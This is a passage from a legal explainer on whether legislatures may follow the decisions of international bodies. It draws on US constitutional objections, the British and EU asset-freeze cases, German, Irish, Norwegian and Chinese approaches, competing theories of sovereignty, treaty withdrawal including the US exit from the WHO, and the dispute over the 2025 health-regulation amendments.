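Congress also planned for a successful challenge. Section 1516a(g)(7)(A) of title 19 of the US Code, as reproduced on congress.wiki, requires the agency to comply with the panel's decision automatically. If a court strikes down that rule, subparagraph (B) takes effect. The president may then accept a panel's decision "as a whole" on behalf of the United States, and the agency must comply only after he does.

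The fallback puts an elected American official, the president, between the panel and the agency. The panel's decision becomes something like a proposal, which the president can accept or ignore but not change. This answers most of the Appointments Clause objection, because the panelists can no longer bind the United States by themselves. It does not restore the courts' role, because the statute also bars judges from reviewing the president's acceptance.

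In practice, the president may have less choice than it appears. When the United States implemented the agreement with Canada, an executive order accepted all panel decisions in advance, in case the fallback ever took effect. In 1998 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that a president had rescinded it. A challenger could argue that a president who accepts every future decision at once has not judged any of them. The government could reply that the president can revoke the order at any time, and that *Braidwood* requires only the discretion to review decisions. That reply is plausible, but the secretary in *Braidwood* had at least a year to consider each recommendation. A president who had to act by a panel's deadline might have much less time.

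### Changing a treaty without a new Senate vote

The other objection is that a treaty amendment, if it is a new agreement between countries, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate like any other treaty. Suppose the solvent treaty uses tacit acceptance, and the president lets the deadline pass without rejecting the limit of 80. The United States then has an international obligation to enforce a limit that the Senate never saw. The D.C. Circuit mentioned this problem among its constitutional doubts in *NRDC v. EPA*.

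Defenders reply that the Senate did consent, because the treaty it approved described how the limit could change. The United States has relied on this reasoning for decades in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, the main treaty on ship safety. Under the 1960 version, it took years for enough governments to accept an amendment. The 1974 version, to which the Senate consented in 1978, therefore introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. Under this procedure, an adopted amendment takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If it takes effect, it still does not bind a country that objected in time.

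After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to require security plans for ships and ports. They adopted the amendment containing these rules in December 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2004 without a new vote in the Senate. The duties of American shipowners and port operators also came from domestic law. Congress had passed the Maritime Transportation Security Act in November 2002, and the Coast Guard wrote regulations under it that matched the international rules.

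The shipping treaty is fairly easy to defend because the procedure covers mostly technical matters, the president can object for the United States, and changes to the treaty's basic articles need express acceptance. Defenders have a weaker argument when a majority can change almost anything and bind the countries that voted no. Even the Harvard student note *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* concedes that a court might find no intelligible principle in an unconstrained power to amend a treaty.

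The objection also matters less when Congress has passed a statute. Congress can regulate solvents by ordinary legislation, so a law requiring factories to keep to 80 does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, whatever the treaty provides. A law that adopts the council's future limits also avoids the treaty objection, though it can still be challenged under the nondelegation doctrine. The treaty objection is strongest if courts apply the amended treaty directly, because then neither house has voted on the rule that binds the factory.

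Some scholars see the Senate's original vote on a treaty as a reason to trust the delegations of power to international bodies that it makes. The law professor John McGinnis has suggested that such delegations should be valid only if the United States makes them by treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In his view, that vote is the safeguard, and a statute passed by narrow majorities in both houses would not be an adequate substitute.

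Senators who dislike a treaty's amendment procedure can also restrict it before they consent to the treaty. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required an American representative to vote on every proposed amendment and the president to submit any adopted amendment to the Senate as a treaty. Similar conditions on the solvent treaty would preserve the Senate's vote on each new limit, but the United States might then miss a deadline that the other twenty-nine members had accepted.

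## How have courts in other countries answered these objections?

European courts have spent less time than American ones on whether a legislature can give away its power to make law. Their leading cases concern what happens to the people affected when it does, and who controls the country's vote in the international body that makes the decisions. The most dramatic arose from UN sanctions.

### The British asset freezes

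The UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), usually called *Ahmed*, concerned two orders that ministers had made under the United Nations Act 1946 to carry out Security Council resolutions on terrorism. The Terrorism Order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. The Al-Qaida Order automatically froze the assets of everyone on the UN sanctions committee's list.

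In August 2007, the Treasury wrote to three brothers in East London under the first order, telling them that they were suspects and that the reasons were too sensitive to explain in full. Police had never arrested or charged them. From then on, anyone who gave them money or handled their property without a Treasury license committed a crime. All three marriages broke down and two of the brothers had disappeared by the time of the judgment, and their lawyer blamed the freeze.

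Hani Youssef, an Egyptian who lived in London with his wife and four of their children, was on the UN list. Another country had proposed his name in 2005 and refused to let Britain tell him which country it was. After that he had no access to money. The family lived on his wife's welfare benefits, and until 2009 she had to report every household purchase to the Treasury, including what her children spent. By then the foreign secretary had concluded that Youssef no longer belonged on the list. Britain asked the committee to remove him in June 2009, but the committee decides by consensus and several members were not ready to agree. His assets therefore stayed frozen under British law, although the British government no longer thought this appropriate.

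### Why the orders exceeded the 1946 Act

The judges read the 1946 Act's phrase "necessary or expedient" in light of the principle of legality, a British rule of interpretation under which general language in a statute does not authorize ministers to override fundamental rights. Parliament must authorize that expressly or by necessary implication, so that its members confront what they are doing and accept the political consequences. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, found no sign that members had done so in 1946. The debates were about sanctions against aggressive states, and nobody had discussed coercive measures against people in Britain.

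The Terrorism Order failed because it went further than the UN required. The resolution behind it required states to freeze the assets of people who commit, attempt or facilitate terrorist acts, and did not mention suspicion. Lord Hope accepted that a test of reasonable suspicion might be expedient, since it made suspects easier to identify. But expediency did not entitle a minister to interfere with basic rights more than the resolution made unavoidable.

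That reasoning did not settle the challenge to the Al-Qaida Order, which froze listed people's assets exactly as the Security Council had demanded. The court struck down this part of the order because it left those people without an effective remedy. Mohammed al-Ghabra, another Londoner, could ask a judge to review the Treasury's decision to treat him as a listed person, but the Treasury would simply reply that he was on the list. No court anywhere could examine why the committee had put him there. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010) records that the court was unanimous on the Terrorism Order and divided six to one on the Al-Qaida Order. Lord Brown dissented because he thought the Al-Qaida Order faithfully carried out Britain's obligations.

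The Treasury argued that Britain would set a bad example if it departed from a system that the UN had created to meet a global threat. The government had made a related argument in 1999, when a House of Commons committee proposed that both houses should have to approve sanctions orders. Ministers refused because a vote against an order would put Britain in breach of its obligations. Any domestic step that a legislature can withhold does carry that risk, but Lord Hope thought it was a weaker reason to do without parliamentary approval once the Security Council had begun to target individuals. Australia and New Zealand had moved their rules on freezing terrorists' assets into ordinary legislation. He also pointed out that British ministers help to make the resolutions, since Britain sits on the Security Council. Unlimited discretion over how to apply the resolutions at home would therefore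 give ministers control of both stages.

The claimants' argument from the European Convention on Human Rights failed. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under other treaties, and the judges followed an earlier ruling that those treaties include the Convention. Article 103 did not override the principle of legality, because that principle belongs to British law and Article 103 only ranks treaties against one another.

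*Ahmed*, like *NRDC v. EPA* in the United States, is a ruling about one statute's wording. It does not prevent Parliament from adopting an international body's future decisions in explicit terms. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 now expressly provides for what the 2006 order had done under general words.

### Fourteen days to legislate

The day after the judgment, the Treasury asked the judges to delay its formal effect by eight weeks for the Terrorism Order and six for the Al-Qaida Order. The three versions of the Terrorism Order then in use accounted for 59 designations, and 22 people and organizations in Britain were on the UN list. The Treasury feared that banks would release the frozen money before Parliament could act.

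The UK Supreme Court refused to suspend its judgment on 4 February 2010, again by six votes to one. Lord Phillips said the orders had never had legal force, so a suspension could not change anyone's rights and would work only if banks wrongly believed that it did. He would not let the court help to "obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Lord Hope dissented this time. He agreed that a suspension would not make the freezes lawful, but he accepted the Treasury's assurance that banks would keep holding the money, and he thought national security justified the delay.

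Lord Rodger had suggested another way to cover such a gap. He thought the 1946 Act would allow even a far-reaching order if it was brief and Parliament replaced it with equivalent legislation as soon as practicable. A government could then act on an international decision at once, but Parliament would still have to vote before the measure became permanent. The other judges did not adopt his suggestion, so it is weak authority.

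Parliament passed the *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010* on 10 February, 14 days after the main judgment and six days after the court refused to suspend that judgment. The Act treated the terrorism orders as valid until the end of the year. It also protected banks that had kept accounts frozen since 4 February, but left the Treasury open to claims for what it had done between then and the Act's passage. The Act did not revive the Al-Qaida Order, because the Treasury planned to enforce the UN list through a European regulation that already applied in Britain.

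The speed is encouraging for anyone who wants a legislature to approve urgent international measures, but it reduced scrutiny. UK Parliament's *Bill freezing terrorist assets passes all Commons stages* (2010) reports that the House of Lords planned to complete all its stages in a single day. Members were also restoring existing freezes, so they did not have to judge a new threat or a new design. A permanent statute replaced the temporary one in December 2010 and required the Treasury to have a reasonable belief, not just a suspicion, before freezing someone's assets for more than 30 days.

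### Kadi and the European Union

A challenge to the regulation that the Treasury hoped to use had already succeeded in court. The EU had copied the UN list into its own law, and in October 2001 it froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. A lower EU court held that it could review the freeze only for violations of the few rules of international law that no treaty can override, because the Security Council had left the EU no choice.

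In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice reversed that ruling by distinguishing the EU's regulation from the Security Council's resolution. The judges said they could not review the resolution. But the UN Charter lets each member decide how to put resolutions into effect at home, so they found that international law did not prevent them from reviewing the regulation. They also found that EU law did not exempt the regulation from review, because a treaty could outrank ordinary EU legislation but not the EU's founding principles, which included respect for fundamental rights.

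The regulation violated those rights because the EU had never told Kadi the evidence against him. Without that evidence, he could not defend himself and the judges could not assess whether the freeze was justified. The judges required the EU to give its reasons when it first froze a person's assets or as soon as possible afterward, but not before, since a warning would let the person move the money.

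The judges insisted that annulling a European regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. This is correct, but it leaves governments owing the UN a freeze that their own law no longer permits. The court reduced this difficulty by keeping Kadi's freeze in force for up to three months while the EU repaired its procedure. The EU's founding treaty expressly allowed the court to preserve the effects of a regulation it had annulled. British judges, who later refused a similar delay, did not have the same power, and the Treasury accepted that a suspension would not make the freezes valid even temporarily.

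A better procedure at the UN might have changed the outcome. Advocate General Maduro, who advised the European court on the case, wrote that a genuinely independent tribunal at the UN might have relieved the EU of its duty to provide review. The judges did not go that far, but they explained in detail why they found the UN procedure inadequate. A person who wanted to leave the list could not appear before the sanctions committee, had no right to see the evidence, and could lose because a single member objected. In December 2009 the Security Council added an ombudsperson to help the committee consider requests for removal. In *Ahmed*, Lord Hope welcomed the change but still found no effective judicial remedy.

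#### The second Kadi judgment

After the first judgment, the EU obtained a summary of the committee's reasons, sent it to Kadi and put him back on its list. He sued again and won. In July 2013 the European court dismissed appeals by the European Commission, the Council of the EU and Britain, as Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial* recounts.

This time the judges explained how closely they would review the facts. According to *Kadi II ECJ confirms annulment of Mr Kadi’s EU listing*, an account by Carter-Ruck, the law firm that represented Kadi, a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis", and evidence must support at least one of the stated reasons. The EU need not disclose everything it has, but the court will disregard any reason that the disclosed material does not support.

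This standard makes it hard for a government to copy an international body's decisions automatically. A government that receives only a name and a short summary may have nothing to show a judge, even if the body had good evidence. To defend the measure in its own courts, the government needs access to that evidence and permission to use it.

*Ahmed* and *Kadi* involved different objections. The claimants in *Ahmed* objected largely to who had made the rule, so an act of Parliament imposing the same freeze would have answered them. Kadi objected that he had not had a fair hearing, and he would have had the same complaint if the EU had drawn up the list itself. His case therefore offers little guidance on whether a legislature may adopt an international body's decisions, but it shows that a government following those decisions must still give people a fair hearing.

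### Germany and the chain from voter to committee

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, expressly allows transfers of sovereign powers to the EU and other international organizations. The main limit is Article 79(3), which protects certain principles, including democracy, even from constitutional amendment. The Federal Constitutional Court calls these principles the country's constitutional identity.

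Any German voter can sue to enforce the limit. Article 38 gives citizens the right to elect the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) treats this as a right to democratic self-determination. Voting would mean little if elected representatives had nothing important left to decide. A German can therefore challenge a transfer of power without showing that it cost her money or affected her business, so German courts have ruled on such transfers far more often than American courts.

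#### The Lisbon judgment

In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the Treaty of Lisbon, which expanded the EU's powers. It allowed Germany to ratify the treaty but held that the EU may not acquire the power to decide the extent of its own authority. It also held that the Bundestag must keep meaningful responsibility for matters that shape citizens' lives, including criminal law, the use of the armed forces, taxation and spending, and social policy.

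The treaty let governments change its terms without negotiating a new treaty, for example by agreeing to replace unanimity with majority voting in a policy area. The court held that Germany's representative could not agree to such a change unless parliament had first passed a law approving it. It struck down part of a companion statute because the statute gave parliament too small a role.

American critics have the same worry about treaties that change without a new Senate vote. The German solution was to identify the important changes and require a domestic vote on each. This is manageable for occasional changes to voting rules, but it would be much harder for a body that makes important decisions every month.

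#### The trade agreement with Canada

The court's case on the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada concerned an international body with continuing powers. More than 190,000 people and the Left party's group in the Bundestag joined complaints against the agreement.

CETA creates a Joint Committee of representatives of Canada and the EU. The committee's decisions bind both sides, subject to their internal procedures. It can amend the agreement's protocols and annexes, which make up most of the text, and issue interpretations that tribunals must follow. The agreement was unclear about whether the two sides would have to approve such amendments separately.

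Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016) explained how the joint committee under CETA, the EU-Canada trade agreement, might bind Germany to a decision it had opposed. The committee acts only by mutual consent, so Canada cannot outvote the EU. But Germany has no seat of its own. National ministers in the Council of the EU decide what the EU's representative will say, usually by qualified majority, so they could outvote Germany. The judges thought democratic oversight would probably be secure only if decisions affecting national powers or the scope of European integration required Germany's approval.

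They nevertheless refused to stop Germany from supporting CETA's provisional application, which would put parts of it into effect before all the member states had ratified it. An injunction might have destroyed the agreement and damaged confidence in Germany and the EU as negotiating partners. They set three conditions, which cep's *CETA clears constitutional court hurdle* (2016) summarizes. Only the parts clearly within the EU's powers could take effect early, the committee's decisions needed sufficient democratic accountability, and Germany had to be able to end the provisional application on its own.

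The German government obtained the necessary safeguards before it voted. A statement in the EU Council's minutes required a common position "by common accord" before the EU's representative could take part in a committee decision, which in effect gave Germany a veto. The European Commission also promised not to propose amendments or binding interpretations at least until the court gave its final ruling.

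Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the complainants in 2022. It still doubted that the committee had enough democratic legitimacy, but it did not have to decide the question because the committee could do nothing without the German representative's consent. The court also stressed that a German minister who votes in Brussels is exercising German public authority and must obey the Basic Law.

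The link to parliament matters as much as the veto, because a minister who can block a decision might still ignore the voters. According to another Federal Constitutional Court decision, the Bundestag passed a motion in September 2016 telling the government to keep it informed about CETA and to exclude certain subjects, including investment protection, from early application. German voters could therefore hold the Bundestag responsible for its instructions and the government for its vote.

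CETA does not let private people rely on it directly in national courts, so the committee could not by itself create a duty for a German company. American courts would probably see no constitutional problem until Congress or an agency acted. The German judges saw a possible problem earlier, when Germany became bound to other governments by a decision it might have opposed.

A drawback of their solution is that if Germany can block the EU's position, so can every other member state, which lets a single government stop the committee from acting. The court never decided the minimum that the Basic Law requires, so the ruling does not establish that only a veto would satisfy it. The ruling also covered only CETA's provisional application. After parliament approved full ratification, three campaign groups filed a new complaint challenging the committees and the tribunals, according to Agence Europe's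 *Three German NGOs lodge a constitutional appeal against ratification of CETA*.

### Ireland and the last word in court

Ireland's Supreme Court found a different problem with CETA. The agreement would let Canadian investors bring claims against Ireland before a special tribunal, and Irish courts would have to enforce the tribunal's awards almost automatically. Patrick Costello, a member of parliament whose Green Party was then in government, sued to stop the government from ratifying CETA after only a vote in the lower house. He argued that voters would first have to amend the Constitution in a referendum.

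In *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (1987), Ireland's Supreme Court stopped the government from ratifying a European treaty that committed it to coordinate its foreign policy with other countries, and Ireland had to hold a referendum. The decision is a strong precedent for later challenges. Irish judges are therefore willing to examine a treaty before it binds the country, when ruling against it would not put the country in breach.

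In *Costello v. Government of Ireland* (2022), the Irish Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the Constitution did not allow the government to ratify CETA as Irish law then stood. The majority objected to the effect on the Irish courts' constitutional role of administering justice. A CETA tribunal might order Ireland to compensate an investor for a measure that the Irish courts had upheld, and under the Arbitration Act 2010 the High Court would have almost no grounds to refuse to enforce the award.

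The court also found, by six votes to one, that the government could ratify CETA without a referendum if Parliament first amended the Arbitration Act. The amendment would have to allow the High Court to refuse to enforce an award that compromised the fundamental principles of the Irish constitutional order or Ireland's obligations under EU law.

This remedy preserves Irish control and would change little in practice, because the High Court would rarely refuse to enforce an award. In the solvent example, a similar clause would let an Irish judge refuse to enforce the council's limit of 80 in an extreme case, but not because she preferred 100. The comparison is imperfect because *Costello* concerned tribunals that decide individual disputes, not a council that makes general rules.

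### Norway's majorities

Under section 115 of Norway's Constitution, the parliament, called the Storting, may by a large majority let an international organization exercise powers that normally belong to Norwegian authorities. Norway must belong to the organization or be joining it, the field must be limited, and the transfer cannot include the power to change the Constitution. At least two-thirds of all members must be present, and three-quarters of those voting must agree. If all 169 members vote, a transfer needs 127 votes, so 43 members can block it.

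Norway does not need the special majority to join an organization whose decisions bind it only under international law. It could therefore join the solvent treaty by an ordinary vote if each new limit needed a Norwegian regulation before it bound factories. Section 115 would apply if the council's limits bound Norwegian factories directly.

Norwegian governments and parliaments have also long accepted that an ordinary majority is enough for a transfer of powers that is not very intrusive, an exception the constitution's text does not mention. In 2021 the Storting asked the Supreme Court for an advisory opinion on new EU railway rules, under which an EU agency could issue safety certificates and approve trains for use in Norway. The full court accepted the exception and found that it covered the railway rules.

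A lawsuit over energy rules tested the exception further. In 2018 the Storting approved a package of EU energy rules by an ordinary majority. The rules let the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors how Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply EU market rules, make binding decisions addressed to Norway's energy regulator. A campaign group called No to the EU argued that the approval needed a three-quarters majority. In October 2023 the Supreme Court, again sitting as a full court, rejected the claim because it considered the transfer of power limited enough for the exception.

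In both cases, the judges considered the kind and extent of the power, how much influence Norwegian authorities kept, whether the transfer could be reversed, and the political and social interests at stake. This approach lets parliament reserve its most demanding procedure for the most important transfers. Its weakness is that a government with a bare majority has an obvious reason to describe a transfer as minor, and several minor transfers can add up to a large one. The exception might well cover a power to calculate discharge limits for a single solvent, but it would be much harder to apply to a power to close factories.

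### China and the absence of a court

Under China's Constitution, the State Council, or cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The Constitution does not specify whether treaties take effect in domestic law automatically or how they rank against statutes. Some statutes have given treaties priority in particular fields.

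Article 30 of the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to carry out its treaties in good faith but does not allow treaties that conflict with the Constitution. Under Article 31, the state must not apply a treaty in a way that harms its sovereignty, national security or public interests. This gives officials a domestic legal basis for limiting how they carry out an international decision.

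Article 35 requires the state to carry out binding Security Council sanctions resolutions and the foreign ministry to issue notices about them. Government departments and provinces must then take the necessary measures, and organizations and individuals in China must comply. The ministry's notice is therefore a domestic step, somewhat like an American president's sanctions order. China also has a veto in the Security Council, so it can block any sanctions resolution.

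In China, no court could hear an argument that a UN decision had taken lawmaking power from the National People's Congress. Chinese courts cannot strike down statutes. The Constitution gives the power to interpret it to the Congress's Standing Committee, which also decides on treaties. The Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits against the government over acts of state in defense and foreign affairs and over orders that apply generally. Citizens can suggest that the Standing Committee review certain regulations, but they cannot force it to rule.

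The sovereignty objection is nevertheless powerful in China as a limit that political institutions place on themselves. They can raise it before joining a treaty, when voting in an international body, or when deciding how to carry out a decision. Other countries would find this limit harder to predict than a court's published doctrine, because the Standing Committee does not have to explain how much international authority it considers too much.

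### Four recurring tests

Four tests recur in the European rulings, although no court applies all of them in the same form. The table shows how each might apply to the solvent council's new limit of 80.

| Test | Main source | When the limit of 80 would be most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Clear legislative authority | *Ahmed* | A minister applies it under a statute that refers only to "necessary or expedient" measures and interferes with basic rights. |
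| An effective remedy | *Kadi* and *Ahmed* | The council orders one named factory to cut its discharge, and no court can examine the evidence against it. |
| A parliamentary link to the body's votes | The German rulings | Other governments can outvote the country, and its parliament has no influence over its representative. |
| How intrusive the transfer is | The Norwegian rulings | The council has wide discretion, its decisions bind factories directly, and the country cannot easily take the power back. |

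In *Costello*, the Irish judges applied a variation of the second test because they wanted their courts to keep a power of refusal even though the tribunal would already have heard both sides.

A legislature can satisfy the first test by wording the statute more clearly. Satisfying the others depends partly on the treaty, since a national statute cannot make the council share its evidence or give the country a veto. If a government considers these tests only after ratification, the other members may have no reason to renegotiate the text. Germany obtained its safeguards on CETA because it could still withhold its vote.

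## Does following an international body's decisions give up sovereignty?

American courts do not enforce a general rule against giving up sovereignty. Someone challenging a statute that follows an international body's decisions has to show that the statute breaks a particular rule, such as the nondelegation doctrine or the Appointments Clause. German and Norwegian law limit transfers of power more directly, but in the United States the sovereignty objection is mainly a political argument about which treaties to join and when to leave them. The objection also covers pressure on a government to follow advice it may legally ignore, which American courts would not treat as a delegation.

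### Three meanings of sovereignty

In one sense, a country is sovereign if its own institutions have final authority over what its law requires. The United States would remain sovereign in this sense under the solvent treaty, because Congress could restore the limit of 100 by statute.

Sovereignty can also mean freedom of action in practice. Suppose the other twenty-nine members responded to such a statute by refusing to buy American chemicals. Congress could still insist on 100, but it might decide that the country could not afford to lose those sales.

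Sovereignty can also mean a country's control over its own territory and people. Jackson's *Sovereignty-Modern* (2003) describes the traditional view of sovereignty as a state's right to monopolize certain powers over both. If the council's inspectors could enter a factory in Ohio, the United States would have given up some of this control, even if Congress could end the inspections by passing a law.

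Scholars often call such losses "sovereignty costs". Bradley and Kelley think the term can mislead, because the ability to make binding treaties is a mark of a sovereign state. Delegation can also increase a country's control, for example over pollution or disease that crosses its borders. Bradley and Kelley expect these losses to be greatest when a treaty affects security, territory or relations between a state and its citizens, and smaller when it covers shared areas such as outer space.

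The same treaty can also require one country to give up more than another. The Dominican Republic and Iran may accept identical limits on nuclear weapons, but the Dominican Republic has neither the ability nor the wish to build such weapons. Similarly, a limit of 80 would require a country with hundreds of solvent factories to give up far more than a country with none, although each might have one vote on the council.

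### Consent as a use of sovereignty

Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, argues that critics overlook consent, and that delegation is usually a way of using sovereignty rather than losing it. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and most treaties let them leave, so an international body controls a state only for as long as the state agrees.

She also identifies several weaknesses in this argument. The people who consent for a country may not be the people who normally make its laws. In the United States, the House of Representatives has no vote on treaties, so a president and the Senate could bypass the House with a treaty. Hathaway recommends that the country make more international agreements by majority vote of both houses. McGinnis, who trusts the Senate's two-thirds vote, recommends the opposite.

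A country's preferences can also change while its obligations stay the same. Hathaway counted 261 entirely new constitutions since 1960 among 187 countries, yet a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties even after a revolution. Domestic constitutions bind later generations too, but people can usually amend them without asking other countries.

Sometimes an international body does something its creators did not expect. The European Court of Justice ruled that European law prevails over national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts, although the founding treaty stated neither principle. Governments that delegate power usually want the body to make decisions they cannot foresee. But Hathaway accepts that their original consent is a poor answer to the sovereignty objection if the body claims a kind of power they never imagined giving it.

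A state's consent can also be less than free. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that Mexico would have preferred no trade agreement at all, but joined NAFTA because an agreement between the United States and Canada would have hurt Mexico if it stayed out.

Hathaway's argument is strongest when sovereignty means final legal authority, because a country that can revoke its consent keeps that authority. The argument is weaker for the other two meanings. A country that has agreed to foreign inspections still has foreign inspectors on its territory, and may find the consequences of refusing them later too severe.

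### Are large delegations rare?

In *The Myth of International Delegation*, Guzman and Landsidle (2008) argue instead that states have delegated very little. They use Bradley and Kelley's broad definition of delegation so that nobody can accuse them of excluding cases by definition. Even so, they find only two conspicuous delegations of decision-making power, to the European Union and to the Security Council, and attribute both to unusual circumstances after the Second World War. Most other delegations are narrow and technical, or let a state opt out.

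They also distinguish a body's formal powers from how its members use them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical by a two-thirds vote, but until then they had always acted by consensus. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can vote on many questions but prefer not to.

In *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often dispute settlement. Guzman and Landsidle reply that none of the nearly one hundred agreements in her data let an outside body make new rules. Seven let the member states do so together, though perhaps only if they all agree.

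Their findings are good evidence against the claim that international bodies are taking over national lawmaking in general. They are less reassuring about a particular treaty, because members may start using its voting rule when they disagree about something important. In December 2020, the UN drug commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the strictest list in the 1961 drug treaty. That vote loosened controls, but the commission can also vote to tighten them.

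### When leaving is slow or disputed

Both replies rely on a country's ability to leave, which helps only if it can leave before it must obey a decision it opposes. The IEA treaty requires twelve months' notice, but members must cut oil consumption within about 23 days of an emergency finding. A member that objected to the cuts would have to make them or break the treaty long before its withdrawal took effect. The notice period also protects the other members, who could not count on a country's oil if that country could leave as soon as they needed it.

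Some treaties have no exit clause. The most important is the UN Charter, which Hathaway notes lawyers generally consider irrevocable. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country normally cannot leave such a treaty on its own. Guzman and Landsidle argue that a country could still leave if an organization gave itself radically new powers, because the convention makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. But the exception does not cover changes that the parties foresaw, and the other members could argue that parties who included an amendment procedure in the treaty foresaw amendments.

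The American withdrawal from the WHO shows how a disputed exit can work. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved a right to leave. According to Dawn, it had to give one year's notice and pay what it owed for the current fiscal year. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and his administration declared it complete on 22 January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* reported that the country had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025.

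CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that the WHO would not consider the withdrawal complete until the United States paid what it owed. The State Department refused to pay. Two days after the announced exit, the WHO said the notice of withdrawal raised issues for its executive board and assembly to consider.

In practice, the United States left the WHO despite the dispute. According to a joint statement published by HHS, the US health department, all American funding and staffing for WHO programs had ended. A poorer country that depended on the WHO's help might find it much harder to treat a disputed exit as final.

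### Who can take the United States out of a treaty?

Congress required the United States to pay its dues before leaving the WHO, in the joint resolution that approved membership. Whether Congress can restrict a president's power to leave a treaty is unsettled. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes.

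In the nineteenth century, presidents usually ended treaties with approval from Congress or the Senate. In 1899 President McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own authority, and over the next century this became the normal practice. Members of Congress sued when President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, but in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who had the power to end treaties.

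The two branches have since taken more extreme positions. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that only the president may decide to leave a treaty and that Congress cannot limit that choice. It was defending the president's decision to leave the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly over one another's territory, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, the first time it had imposed such a ban for any treaty.

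Defenders of presidential power compare leaving a treaty to dismissing an official, which a president can often do alone even if the Senate confirmed the appointment. Their opponents compare it to repealing a statute, which takes an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might be more willing to decide the question now that a statute directly forbids a withdrawal from NATO. But anyone who sued would first have to show that leaving NATO had injured them in particular.

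This uncertainty matters for a statute that follows an international body, because leaving the treaty does not repeal the statute. Suppose federal law requires factories to meet "the limit most recently set by the council", and the president withdraws from the solvent treaty. Unless the statute made the duty depend on membership, the factory in Ohio would still have to obey a council on which the United States no longer had a vote. Congress could repeal the statute, but if a president vetoed the repeal, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

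### The League of Nations and the Bricker Amendment

The sovereignty objection helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Under Article X of the League's Covenant, members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against outside attack, and the League's Council would "advise upon" how to do so. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge and other critics feared that this would commit the country to wars Congress had not approved.

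In August 1919, President Wilson told senators that Article X of the League of Nations Covenant imposed a moral obligation, not a legal one, so Congress would remain free to decide. He added that the League's Council generally had to be unanimous and that the United States would have a seat on it. Senator Warren Harding asked what use the article would be if it created only a moral obligation. Wilson replied that a moral obligation was more binding than a legal one. He was defending the country's final legal authority while conceding that it would lose some freedom of action.

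Lodge proposed a condition that the United States would have no duty under Article X unless Congress accepted that duty in each case. Wilson rejected this and urged his supporters to vote against the treaty with Lodge's conditions. The Senate rejected the treaty both with and without them in November 1919. In March 1920 it voted 49 to 35 in favor of a version with conditions, seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

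In the early 1950s, Senator John Bricker of Ohio led a campaign to amend the Constitution. His supporters worried that UN human rights treaties would change American law without a vote of the House. They also objected to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), where the Supreme Court held that a treaty can allow Congress to pass laws that would otherwise exceed its powers. Bricker's January 1953 proposal would have barred any treaty from letting an international organization "supervise, control, or adjudicate" Americans' constitutional rights or other essentially domestic matters.

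President Eisenhower opposed the amendment because he thought it would weaken his control of foreign policy. On 26 February 1954, the Senate voted on a milder version by Senator Walter George. George's version would have voided any treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution, and required an act of Congress before an international agreement other than a treaty became domestic law. The vote was 60 to 31, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The House and 36 of the 48 states would also have had to approve the amendment.

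The Supreme Court later gave Bricker's supporters some of what they wanted by protecting constitutional rights from treaties in *Reid v. Covert* and limiting treaties' domestic force in *Medellin*. George's version would not have stopped Congress from passing a law that followed the solvent council's future limits, because that law would itself be an act of Congress. Bricker's 1953 proposal came closer to the present objection, though it restricted treaties and did not mention statutes.

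### What critics of the WHO claimed

On 18 July 2025, six months before it left the WHO, the United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. In a joint statement published by HHS, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that the amendments would give the WHO undue influence over American health policy, used vague language, and did too little about political influence on the organization, especially from China. Italy also rejected the amendments, 9colonne reported.

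HHS's press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) compared that claim and others with the text of the amended regulations.

| What US officials claimed | What the amended regulations provide |
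|---|---|
| The WHO could order "global lockdowns" and travel restrictions. | The WHO can recommend measures, but its recommendations are "non-binding advice". |
| Countries would sign over their power in health emergencies. | Countries keep the sovereign right to make and carry out their own health laws. |
| Countries would have to adopt digital health documents. | Vaccination certificates may be digital, but countries can keep using paper. |
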